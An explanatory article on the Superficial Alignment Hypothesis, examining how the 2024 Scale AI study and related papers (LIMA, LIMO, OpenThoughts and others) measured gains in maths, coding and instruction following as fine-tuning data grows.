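# "Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis": the 2024 Scale AI study of how fine-tuning data improves language models

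## What LIMA claimed and how the 2024 study set out to test it

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the idea that a large language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and skill in the first and largest stage of its training, and that later training mostly teaches it how to present what it has already learned. A group led by researchers at Meta proposed it in May 2023. In 2024, three researchers at Scale AI set out to test it on mathematics, coding and other tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

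If the hypothesis holds, a developer with a good pre-trained model needs only a small, carefully chosen set of fine-tuning examples. If it fails, adding more examples will keep improving the model, and someone has to write or buy them.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, trillions of tokens for recent models. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given an exam question, it may write the answer, or it may write more exam questions.

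Post-training covers everything after that. The most common form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. The model produces its own answers, and the training rewards the kind that people prefer and penalises the kind they dislike. Both the Meta group and the Scale AI group used SFT alone. RLHF is relevant mainly because several of the models that Meta compared with LIMA had gone through it.

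Much of this literature uses "alignment" loosely to mean post-training, which is narrower than the word's meaning in AI safety. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by writing that developers "adapt" a model to a task.

### LIMA's experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"), fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. The resulting model is also called LIMA. Other developers at the time were fine-tuning on datasets of millions of examples.

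The LIMA team chose the 1,000 examples so that the prompts would cover many subjects and the answers would share one consistent voice, that of a helpful assistant. Four hundred came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. From Stack Exchange they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, and removed those that were very short, very long or written in the first person.

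The team gave 300 test prompts to LIMA and five other models, then showed crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which was better, or whether neither was significantly better. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, it agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, close to the 82% agreement among the workers themselves.

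The 43% includes ties. Annotators strictly preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's in 18% of cases and GPT-4's in 57%. The test prompts were also not fully independent of the training prompts. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the people who wrote the two sets. Even so, fine-tuning on a thousand examples had improved the base model by a surprising amount.

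A smaller experiment on conversation supports the same conclusion. LIMA's training data contained no dialogues, and 45.2% of its responses in ten live conversations were rated "excellent". After the team added 30 dialogues to the training data, the share rose to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how to converse, and the team took the increase as evidence that the model already had the ability.

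LIMA's test of data quantity matters most for the later dispute. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. They drew five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The ratings stayed flat as the samples grew. But with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, varied Stack Exchange questions led to higher ratings than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, and filtering the answers for quality raised ratings by about half a point. Zhou and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind might not help, while more varied prompts and better answers would.

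A flat line on this measure doesn't rule out improvement, because ChatGPT graded how helpful an answer looked and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. A model could get better at arithmetic, for example, without its grade changing.

### The hypothesis and the missing benchmarks

In the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and fine-tuning steers it towards those answers. They inferred that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, one could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model" with "a rather small set of ...".

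Early critics said the evidence was too narrow for a claim about knowledge and capabilities in general. The team relied on judges' preferences between answers and reported no results on task benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers used to measure mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes on post-training, makes a related point in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He writes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but those gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities.

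One follow-up did add benchmarks. In *LIMIT*, Jha (2023) fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 60,000 examples, and found that 1,000 to 6,000 were enough for good performance both on traditional language benchmarks and when a model judged the answers. This supports LIMA's claim somewhat. But the benchmarks measured the probability the model assigned to a given text, so the model did not have to work through a problem and write out a solution.

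More recent support comes from prompting without fine-tuning. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (NAACL 2025), Lake, Choi and Durrett found that careful prompting of a base model recovers much of the behaviour of its aligned counterpart. On open-ended questions from LIMA's own data, the best of five prompted answers scored 0.33 for word overlap with the aligned model's answer, while the aligned model's answers scored 0.34 on average with one another. However, the most successful prompts included a summary of the answer to be imitated, and the study used only models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result is better evidence about chat than about mathematics.

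### Three claims and three questions

The 2024 study grew out of the complaint about benchmarks. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that LIMA and its successors had mostly tested chatbot-style conversation, where a cosmetic change of style can improve results a lot, and had scored it by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Because a win rate depends on the model used for comparison, it gives no fixed scale for measuring how much another thousand examples improve a model.

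Mohit Raghavendra, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, did the research while at Scale AI, where Vaskar Nath and Sean Hendryx worked. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the value of extra examples. The three give a similar reason for the study, which is that collecting such data is slow and expensive, and developers need to know what they gain from it.

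"Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" breaks the hypothesis into three claims and poses three research questions. The table lists each claim with the LIMA passage it is based on and the question that tests it.

| Claim according to Raghavendra and colleagues | Wording of Zhou and colleagues | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of examples can "saturate a model's performance" on a task | A small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a pre-trained model | How does performance change with the number of fine-tuning examples? |
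| Post-training is "largely about style" and teaches no new capabilities | Alignment is "largely about learning style"; capabilities come "almost entirely" from pre-training | Does the model get better at the task, or does it only learn the style of response? |
| A model learns its knowledge "entirely during pre-training" | A model learns its knowledge "almost entirely during pretraining" | Can a model take in knowledge from after its training cutoff, the date at which its pre-training text ends? |

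The study runs one experiment for each question. The first measures accuracy as the number of fine-tuning examples grows and fits a power law to the results. The second sorts a model's mistakes into formatting errors and reasoning errors, and also compares LIMA's dataset with task-specific data. The third fine-tunes a model on news events from after its training cutoff, then asks it about them. All three start from base models, because the developers of a ready-made assistant have probably already trained it on such tasks.

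### Where the paraphrase departs from LIMA's wording

Two of the changes visible in the table make the hypothesis easier to refute.

In their list of claims, Raghavendra and colleagues change LIMA's "almost entirely" to "entirely" when they describe how much of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. Their experiment with new facts depends on this change. A single fact that a model learns in fine-tuning and can then use is a counterexample to the strict version, but not to LIMA's. A model that learns a hundred news items after reading trillions of tokens has still learned almost everything it knows in pre-training, and no experiment of that size could show otherwise. Raghavendra and colleagues don't use the strict wording everywhere. They write "almost all" in their abstract and only "most of" on Scale AI's page about the study.

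The other change matters more because the experiment on the number of examples depends on it. Performance is saturated when further examples no longer improve it. A model is sufficiently tuned when it is good enough, but Zhou and colleagues never say for what. A model can be good enough for most of its users and still improve with ten times the data. If performance keeps rising as examples are added, that is evidence against saturation, but it doesn't show whether a thousand examples were sufficient.

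The stronger reading does have some basis in LIMA. Zhou and colleagues reported a plateau in their test with the 7B model and presented it as a surprising finding about data quantity, so a reader could reasonably take them to mean that fine-tuning saturates early. But the plateau was in ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings, for one source of general questions. The paraphrase extends this to accuracy on "a given task", which LIMA did not measure. That is a different claim, though arguably the more useful one to test if a developer is deciding whether to pay for more maths examples.

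The paraphrase is closer to the original on style and capabilities, though it again drops "almost". However, neither paper defines a capability. Zhou and colleagues expected fine-tuning to "expose the knowledge and capabilities" that a model already had, so they too would expect a fine-tuned model to solve problems that the base model got wrong. Better reasoning after fine-tuning could come from a new ability or from elicitation, which means bringing out an existing one. The experiment on format and reasoning must distinguish between the two to count against LIMA.

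Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to these loose terms. In their account, the 2024 study took the hypothesis to imply that performance on a task should saturate quickly, which the original wording neither states nor rules out. They instead build the level of performance into the definition. For a task T and a target score δ, they define C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches δ when it has access to the weights θ of a pre-trained model. Any fine-tuning data the program needs counts towards this length. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, the length is small at a fairly high δ.

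If 500 examples bring a model to, say, 60% on a maths test, that counts in favour of the hypothesis at δ = 60%, even if accuracy rises to 75% with thousands more. The definition sets no threshold for "small" or "high". Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to set either one, and they study the trade-off between length and performance instead.

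## How accuracy grows with the number of fine-tuning examples

In their first experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on increasingly large samples of data and measured accuracy after each run. They used three families of open models: Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, and Mistral AI's Mistral. They began with the smallest model in each family, which has 7 or 8 billion parameters, and later added Llama models with up to 70 billion.

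The experiment covered four tasks:

- **Maths.** The models trained on up to 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and took its test of 1,319 further problems.
- **Multihop questions.** These require finding one fact and using it to find another. The SubQA dataset supplied 2,700 questions for training and 100 for testing.
- **Coding.** The models trained on 10,000 examples from a collection called StarCoder Self-Align. The test was HumanEval+, which runs the model's code to see if it works.
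- **Instruction following.** The test was IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as a word limit. There were two alternative training sets, 5,000 examples from Conifer and 15,000 from Dolly.

The sample sizes were 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, up to the size of each dataset. Each run fine-tuned all of the model's weights for three epochs, or passes through the sample. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples.

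The batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes before each update to its weights, changed with the sample size. For the smaller models it was 2 for samples of up to 100, 8 for samples of up to 1,000 and 16 for larger samples. Raghavendra and colleagues found that batch size had a big effect when samples were small, so accuracy at the small-sample end of each curve depends partly on this choice.

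### The power law

They report that accuracy closely follows a power law:

P = a·D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. The constant a is the accuracy the curve gives for fine-tuning on a single example. Ten times the data multiplies P by 10^(1/b), so accuracy grows more slowly when b is larger.

For Llama-3-8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of about 35.5% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. The table shows the same calculations for this model's other fits.

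| Task (Llama-3-8B) | a | b | Accuracy at 100 examples | Accuracy at 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | × 1.35 |
| Multihop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | × 1.34 |
| Coding | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | × 1.10 |
| Instruction following, Conifer | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | × 1.21 |
| Instruction following, Dolly | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | × 1.12 |

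The gain from more examples varies a lot by task. On coding, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds about 3 points, so a developer might reasonably conclude that accuracy has leveled off.

Every fitted exponent (1/b) is well below 1, so each added example improves accuracy less than the one before. On the maths curve, the 900 examples between 100 and 1,000 add about 12 points, and the next 6,500 add about 14. A developer who pays a fixed price per example would pay roughly six times as much per point for those 6,500 examples as for the 900 before them.

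### Testing the fit

The formula fails when there are no examples or very many. With no examples, it gives an accuracy of zero, but base models can solve some of these problems without fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K for the three base models they tested. For Llama-3-8B on maths, the formula gives accuracies above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

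Other curves would fit the results about as well as the power law. The obvious alternative is a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in examples adds a fixed number of points. If it matches the power law at 100 and 7,500 examples, it gives 49.9% accuracy at 1,000, compared with 48.0% for the power law. Chance alone produces an error of about 1.4 points either way on a test of 1,319 questions, so five or six measurements per curve are hardly enough to distinguish curves 2 points apart. The choice would matter to anyone who extended the curves, since at 100,000 examples the power law gives 88% and the logarithmic curve 79%.

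The fits seem loose when compared with the study's other numbers. Its comparison of model sizes includes a second fit for Llama-3-8B on maths, with a at 18.18 and b at 7.28, which differs from the first by about a point within the measured range. In a separate comparison, the same model trained on 1,000 examples scored 46.5% on maths, close to the curve, but 36% on multihop questions, where the curve gives 28%. The multihop test has only 100 questions, so the score has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

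None of this changes the simpler finding that maths accuracy was still rising at the end of the training set. It rose 14 points after the first thousand examples, far more than noise would explain. This counts against the claim that a small number of examples saturates performance, which is how Raghavendra and colleagues paraphrased LIMA.

### Model size, data quality and contamination

Larger models did better with the same data. On the fitted maths curves, Llama-3-70B reaches 53% accuracy with 100 examples, more than Llama-3-8B reaches with 1,000. With 7,500 examples, the larger model reaches 86% and the smaller 62%.

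Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that larger models "scale even better", with gains that increase as data grows. The coefficients support this only in part. Llama-3-70B gains more points than the 8B model from each tenfold increase in maths data, but it starts higher and its proportional gain is smaller (a factor of 1.29 against 1.37). Across both Llama families and all three tasks in this comparison, a larger model always has a larger a, while b, which sets the proportional gain, rises in some cases and falls in others. Greater size therefore reliably gives a higher curve, but not a higher b, which fits LIMA's view that a model's abilities come mostly from pre-training. The 70B curves are also based on fewer training runs, because those runs were expensive.

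The two instruction-following datasets also give some support to LIMA, which found that better data helped more than extra data of the same kind. On the fitted curves, Llama-3-8B scores about 48% on IFEval with 10,000 Dolly examples and reaches the same score with fewer than 200 Conifer examples. But Conifer's prompts are full of explicit constraints, much like those in IFEval, while Dolly's are ordinary questions such as how to take up running, so "quality" here may largely mean resemblance to the test. Accuracy also kept rising with more Conifer examples, which is unexpected given the flat line in LIMA.

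GSM8K is a public dataset, so its test questions may have been in the models' pre-training text, and a model could score well from memorised answers. As a last check, Raghavendra and colleagues tested their maths-trained Llama-3-8B models on GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the same style. Accuracy showed a similar upward trend, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain the shape of the curve.

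### A reply based on program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that a few examples aren't enough to reach the best performance on many tasks. But they say this doesn't refute the hypothesis as they define it, in terms of the shortest program that adapts a model to reach a chosen score. Under that definition, performance may keep rising with longer programs.

They estimated that shortest length, which they call task complexity, by building three kinds of programs. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and some contain a small set of additional weights. The length includes everything in the program except standard software libraries.

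Olmo3-32B, an open base model, reached 72.2% accuracy on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. A program about 275 times as long, at roughly 151 kilobytes, raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the largest programs did not improve on that substantially. Pre-training data, by comparison, runs to terabytes.

By this standard, the 2024 maths curve looks less damaging to the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest training set, also for maths, is under 4 megabytes, so a model that needs thousands of examples still needs very little information compared with what it got from pre-training.

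Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure is an upper bound. The researchers also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without the model, which they would need to know to say how much the model contributes. The measure also excludes the work of finding the program. A developer may have to search a large dataset for the few examples or the prompt that works best, and still has to pay for that dataset.

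Results also vary between models. SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. Because there is no agreed limit on what counts as short, it is hard to say whether this result contradicts the hypothesis. This version of the hypothesis is therefore harder to refute, which is part of why it avoids the objection about saturation.

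### LIMO and its 817 examples

The best-known case for small datasets in reasoning is *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 817 maths problems with long, carefully checked solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, and 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Ye and colleagues chose the training problems from tens of millions, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve.

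Fine-tuning on LIMO's 817 examples was only the last step of the model's training. Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 describes more than a million supervised examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Before it was trained on LIMO's data, this model already scored 79.4% on MATH500 and 16.5% on AIME. Raghavendra and colleagues chose base models to avoid the effects of earlier post-training.

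The same 817 examples helped an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, much less. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to better pre-training in Qwen2.5, particularly on maths and code. That is plausible, but Alibaba had also post-trained both models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training.

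LIMO's careful selection of examples may not have mattered much. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 long maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, without LIMO's elaborate selection. The resulting model averaged 55.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.8% for LIMO when tested in the same way.

Sun and colleagues also reversed one of LIMO's main comparisons. Ye and colleagues had found that a model trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset of 114,000 examples, scored only 50.2% on AIME. Sun and colleagues measured 64.2% for OpenThinker-32B, a public model trained on that dataset from the same initial model.

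### Longer curves from 2025 and 2026

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) set out to extend the 2024 result well past 10,000 examples. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 50,000 to 400,000 maths examples, with one pass through the data. Maths accuracy rose with each increase in the number of examples, but with diminishing returns. On tasks outside the training data, such as logic and reasoning about code, scores fluctuated and sometimes fell.

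Their work also shows that accuracy after fine-tuning depends heavily on pre-training. When two models were fine-tuned on the same 100,000 examples, the one first trained on tens of billions of tokens of mathematical text scored 21% on a corrected version of the GSM8K test, and the one without that training scored 6%. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model with far more pre-training, exceeds both scores after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

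Sun and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples, tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, and sorted its 30 problems by difficulty. The table gives average accuracy over repeated attempts. The last two rows show public models that other developers trained from the same Qwen2.5 model.

| Training examples | All 30 problems | 10 medium problems | 12 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
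| 100 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 45.0% | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 93.4% | 28.4% |
| 5,000 | 62.9% | 91.3% | 47.9% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 97.5% | 52.1% |
| 20,000 | 63.8% | 93.8% | 49.0% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker-32B) | 64.2% | 95.0% | 47.9% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2-32B) | 71.7% | 97.5% | 64.6% |

No single power law fits the overall scores, because going from 100 examples to 1,000 multiplies accuracy by 6.7, while the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.2. The training settings may explain part of the first increase, since the 100-example run made only about 16 updates with a batch size of 32 and five epochs. But accuracy on the medium problems does level off early, as LIMA's supporters would expect, reaching over 90% with 1,000 examples.

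Sun and colleagues describe accuracy on the hard problems as rising logarithmically and leveling off near 65%. The rise is clear up to 10,000 examples. The plateau is less certain because it is based on one model, and OpenThinker-32B did no better with 114,000 examples than their own model did with 5,000. On four other problems, which they classed as extremely hard, accuracy stayed at or near zero for every sample size.

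Difficulty matters in the same way in larger experiments. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples of 316 to about a million examples. Between 100,000 examples and their full set of 1.2 million, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 69.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 89.0% to 90.0% on MATH500. Accuracy on many of their other maths and coding tests was still improving at about a million examples. More data made no difference on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

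Their curves also had dips and jumps, which repeated training and testing did not fully explain. As in the 2024 study, the training settings changed with the sample size. Training ran for 13 epochs on the smallest samples and 5 on the largest, with different learning rates. The curves therefore show what a developer can achieve at each size, but they don't isolate the effect of the data.

The most recent curve is for agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded task attempts. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%. They report strong gains as the training set grew, and their dataset gave better results than other open datasets at every size they compared.

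In their largest runs, drawing more examples from the few best sources brought diminishing returns, so they had to add new sources to keep improving. Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with samples of a few thousand examples.

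## Whether the gains come from better format or better reasoning

The extra examples may have improved the model's maths performance by improving its reasoning, or by teaching it to lay out its work in a way that let it use reasoning it already had. The rising maths curve is consistent with both explanations. Raghavendra and colleagues designed their second experiment to tell them apart.

### A thousand chat examples against a thousand maths examples

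Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K maths or multihop questions. They measured accuracy on each task's test. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the LIMA-trained copy's answer to each test question with the task-trained copy's and choose the better one, using the prompt from the LIMA paper.

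| Test | Accuracy with LIMA data | Accuracy with task data | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model | GPT-4o preferred the task-trained model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The judgments of GPT-4o, the judge, matched the accuracy scores on multihop questions, but on maths it nearly always preferred the LIMA-trained model, which was much less accurate than the maths-trained one. Their maths accuracies differ by 31.8 percentage points, so only the maths-trained model was right on at least that share of the questions. GPT-4o preferred that model on only about three of the 1,319 questions. Even if every tie fell on questions where only the maths-trained model was right, GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on about 16% of the test.

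Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for chatbot-style answers. A win rate can therefore be badly misleading about correctness, though the multihop result shows that the size of the problem depends on the task. A high win rate is poor evidence about reasoning, but this doesn't undermine LIMA's human preference results, which came from general questions and human judges.

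The accuracy gap is harder to interpret because the maths-trained model may have benefited from practising on problems much like those in the test, from seeing a thousand examples of how to set out a solution, or both.

### Sorting the wrong answers

For the error analysis, Raghavendra and colleagues used the Llama-3-8B base model and versions of it fine-tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. They collected each model's wrong answers on the maths and multihop tests. GPT-4o then checked every wrong answer for format and reasoning errors, and the maths answers for arithmetic errors too. Each check used a separate prompt, and a single answer could have more than one type of error.

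The required maths format comes from a version of GSM8K that breaks each solution into sub-questions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. Slightly shortened, the expected answer looks like this:

```
How many clips did she sell in May? ** 48/2 = 24 clips.
How many did she sell altogether? ** 48+24 = 72 clips.
#### 72
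```

The four hash marks separate the working from the final answer. Multihop answers must also go through sub-questions, and GPT-4o is instructed to count skipping straight to the final answer as a format error.

Format errors fell with the first 100 examples and then leveled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra and colleagues correlated each type of error with the total number of mistakes. For reasoning errors, r² (the share of variation explained by a straight-line fit) was 0.98 on maths and 0.99 on multihop questions, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for format errors. They concluded that better reasoning drives the gains, and that the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis may hold only for style and formatting.

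The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. Each one uses about four training levels, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.93 could easily be chance. Any two quantities that both fall as the training data grows will tend to correlate strongly, as format errors do here. The comparison also favors reasoning errors, because a faulty step usually makes the final answer wrong, so the number of reasoning errors has to follow the number of wrong answers fairly closely.

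The maths labels could be biased in the same direction. GPT-4o's prompt for reasoning errors in maths describes the response as "incorrect", while the maths prompts for format and arithmetic do not. GPT-4o will probably flag a faulty step more often when the prompt says the answer is wrong.

The timing of the changes is better evidence. Between 100 examples and the full training set, format errors stayed roughly level, while maths accuracy on the fitted curve rose from about 35% to 62%. Better formatting, at least as GPT-4o checked it, can't explain that rise.

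### The base model with worked examples in its prompt

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model acquired a new ability, because the base model's score can be far below what it is able to do. The tests were zero-shot, so that worked examples in the prompt would not add to the gains from fine-tuning. But without examples to follow, a base model may not work through a problem at all.

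Meta's report on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the pre-trained 8B model a few-shot score of 57.2% on GSM8K, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Few-shot means that the prompt includes worked examples. In a separate test with 16 worked examples, the model scored 60.0%, with a margin of 9.6 points.

A handful of examples in the prompt raised the base model's score more than fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which brought it to 46.5%. On the fitted curve, fine-tuning needs about 3,800 examples to match the few-shot score of 57.2%, and the full training set of 7,500 adds only 5 points more. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the high few-shot score. Meta found overlapping text in its pre-training data for 41% of the GSM8K test, but estimated that the overlap didn't raise the 8B model's score.

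The comparison is rough, because Meta's figures are for Llama 3.1, a slightly later version of the model. Raghavendra and colleagues also generated answers with a setting that discourages repetition, which may lower maths scores because a solution has to reuse its own numbers. Still, the model probably already had most of the ability that fine-tuning appeared to add on GSM8K.

After fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand carefully chosen chat examples, the model solved only 14.7% of these problems, though it can solve more than half with the right prompt. If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, LIMA's data was bad at bringing this one out.

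### Teaching or elicitation

Raghavendra and colleagues write that post-training can improve a model's reasoning or help the model "learn to apply it effectively," but their experiments can't distinguish between the two.

Nathan Lambert prefers to explain post-training as elicitation. His Interconnects essay compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a chassis and an engine and then gains a lot of speed by refining the aerodynamics and other systems. But he rejects the word "superficial" because he thinks the changes go well beyond tone. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests.

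Lambert says the 2024 study made it clear that post-training can teach new skills. He adds that knowing when a skill is entirely new is hard, and that it is often safer to assume pre-training covered it. He also considers eliciting existing skills far more efficient than teaching new ones. In his account, reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can improve maths performance more than supervised training on millions of examples.

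Either way, fine-tuning depends on what the model learned in pre-training. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights instead of pre-trained ones, its best GSM8K score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained model.

### Changing only the output layer

One way to make "superficial" precise is to restrict which part of the model can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a Llama-2 base model except the output layer, the last step, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained this layer to imitate the token choices of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's post-trained version.

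| GSM8K accuracy | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths on average, and all of its gain on tests of harmful and toxic answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial in their sense, but that reasoning also needs changes deeper in the model.

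In one example, the question asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, with a price per dozen for each. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it multiplied each price by the right quantity and set out the sum correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. The new output layer could affect only the choice of the next token, yet it led the model to a correct plan. This suggests that the base model could already represent the problem well enough to solve most of it.

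Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that limiting "superficial" to what a new output layer can express is unjustified. They found that using a new output layer gives neither short programs nor high accuracy.

### A little fine-tuning before further training

If format and reasoning are separate things to learn, a developer could teach them in separate stages. Mohit Raghavendra, who led the 2024 study, tested something close to this a few months later with Kang and Ritter. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), they divided a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one.

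Preference training alone did little to improve maths performance. With Llama-3.1-8B and a total of 10,000 examples, moving less than 10% of them to an initial round of SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The benefit for instruction following was more gradual.

The three researchers read 50 of the maths answers to find out why. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to work step by step. Preference training alone produced some step-by-step answers but didn't teach the exact format. The small amount of SFT fixed the format. They suggest that this helps because their preference method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and a model that starts out writing one-word answers must move far before it can benefit from comparisons between worked solutions.

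In a later summary of both papers, Raghavendra writes that a little SFT gives a model the habit of multistep reasoning, even if not always correct, and that later training makes the reasoning more accurate. Format and reasoning are therefore less distinct than they appear from the error labels. A model works out a maths problem partly by writing down the steps, so a format that requires steps can improve the reasoning itself.

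### Eight wrong sums

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) separated the two stages more sharply. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the training reinforced attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

Some of the SFT data taught the model only how to lay out an answer. Each example had an addition question, one line of working and a final answer. In one version the sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts after reinforcement learning.

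| SFT before reinforcement learning | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight layout-only examples, correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight layout-only examples, wrong sums | 69.30% |

Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the improvement over reinforcement learning alone presumably came from their layout. In another part of the experiment, Misra and colleagues replaced the correct GSM8K solutions with corrupted ones. When all the solutions were corrupted, accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60%. Across all their runs, accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after reinforcement learning.

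The 8-point advantage of wrong sums over correct ones has no obvious cause and may be due to chance variation between runs. With larger sets of layout-only examples, both versions beat the correct GSM8K solutions. These scores also depend on the reinforcement learning, which used thousands of problems with correct final answers, as well as on the eight examples.

Part of the 35% is due to layout alone, because the scoring program accepted only answers in the exact required form. With 32 attempts per problem, the model that had skipped SFT solved 80.1%, and the best of the others were less than 10 points ahead. This suggests the early SFT mostly made correct answers more frequent. The experiment covered one small model and one dataset, and larger models may need even less help with layout.

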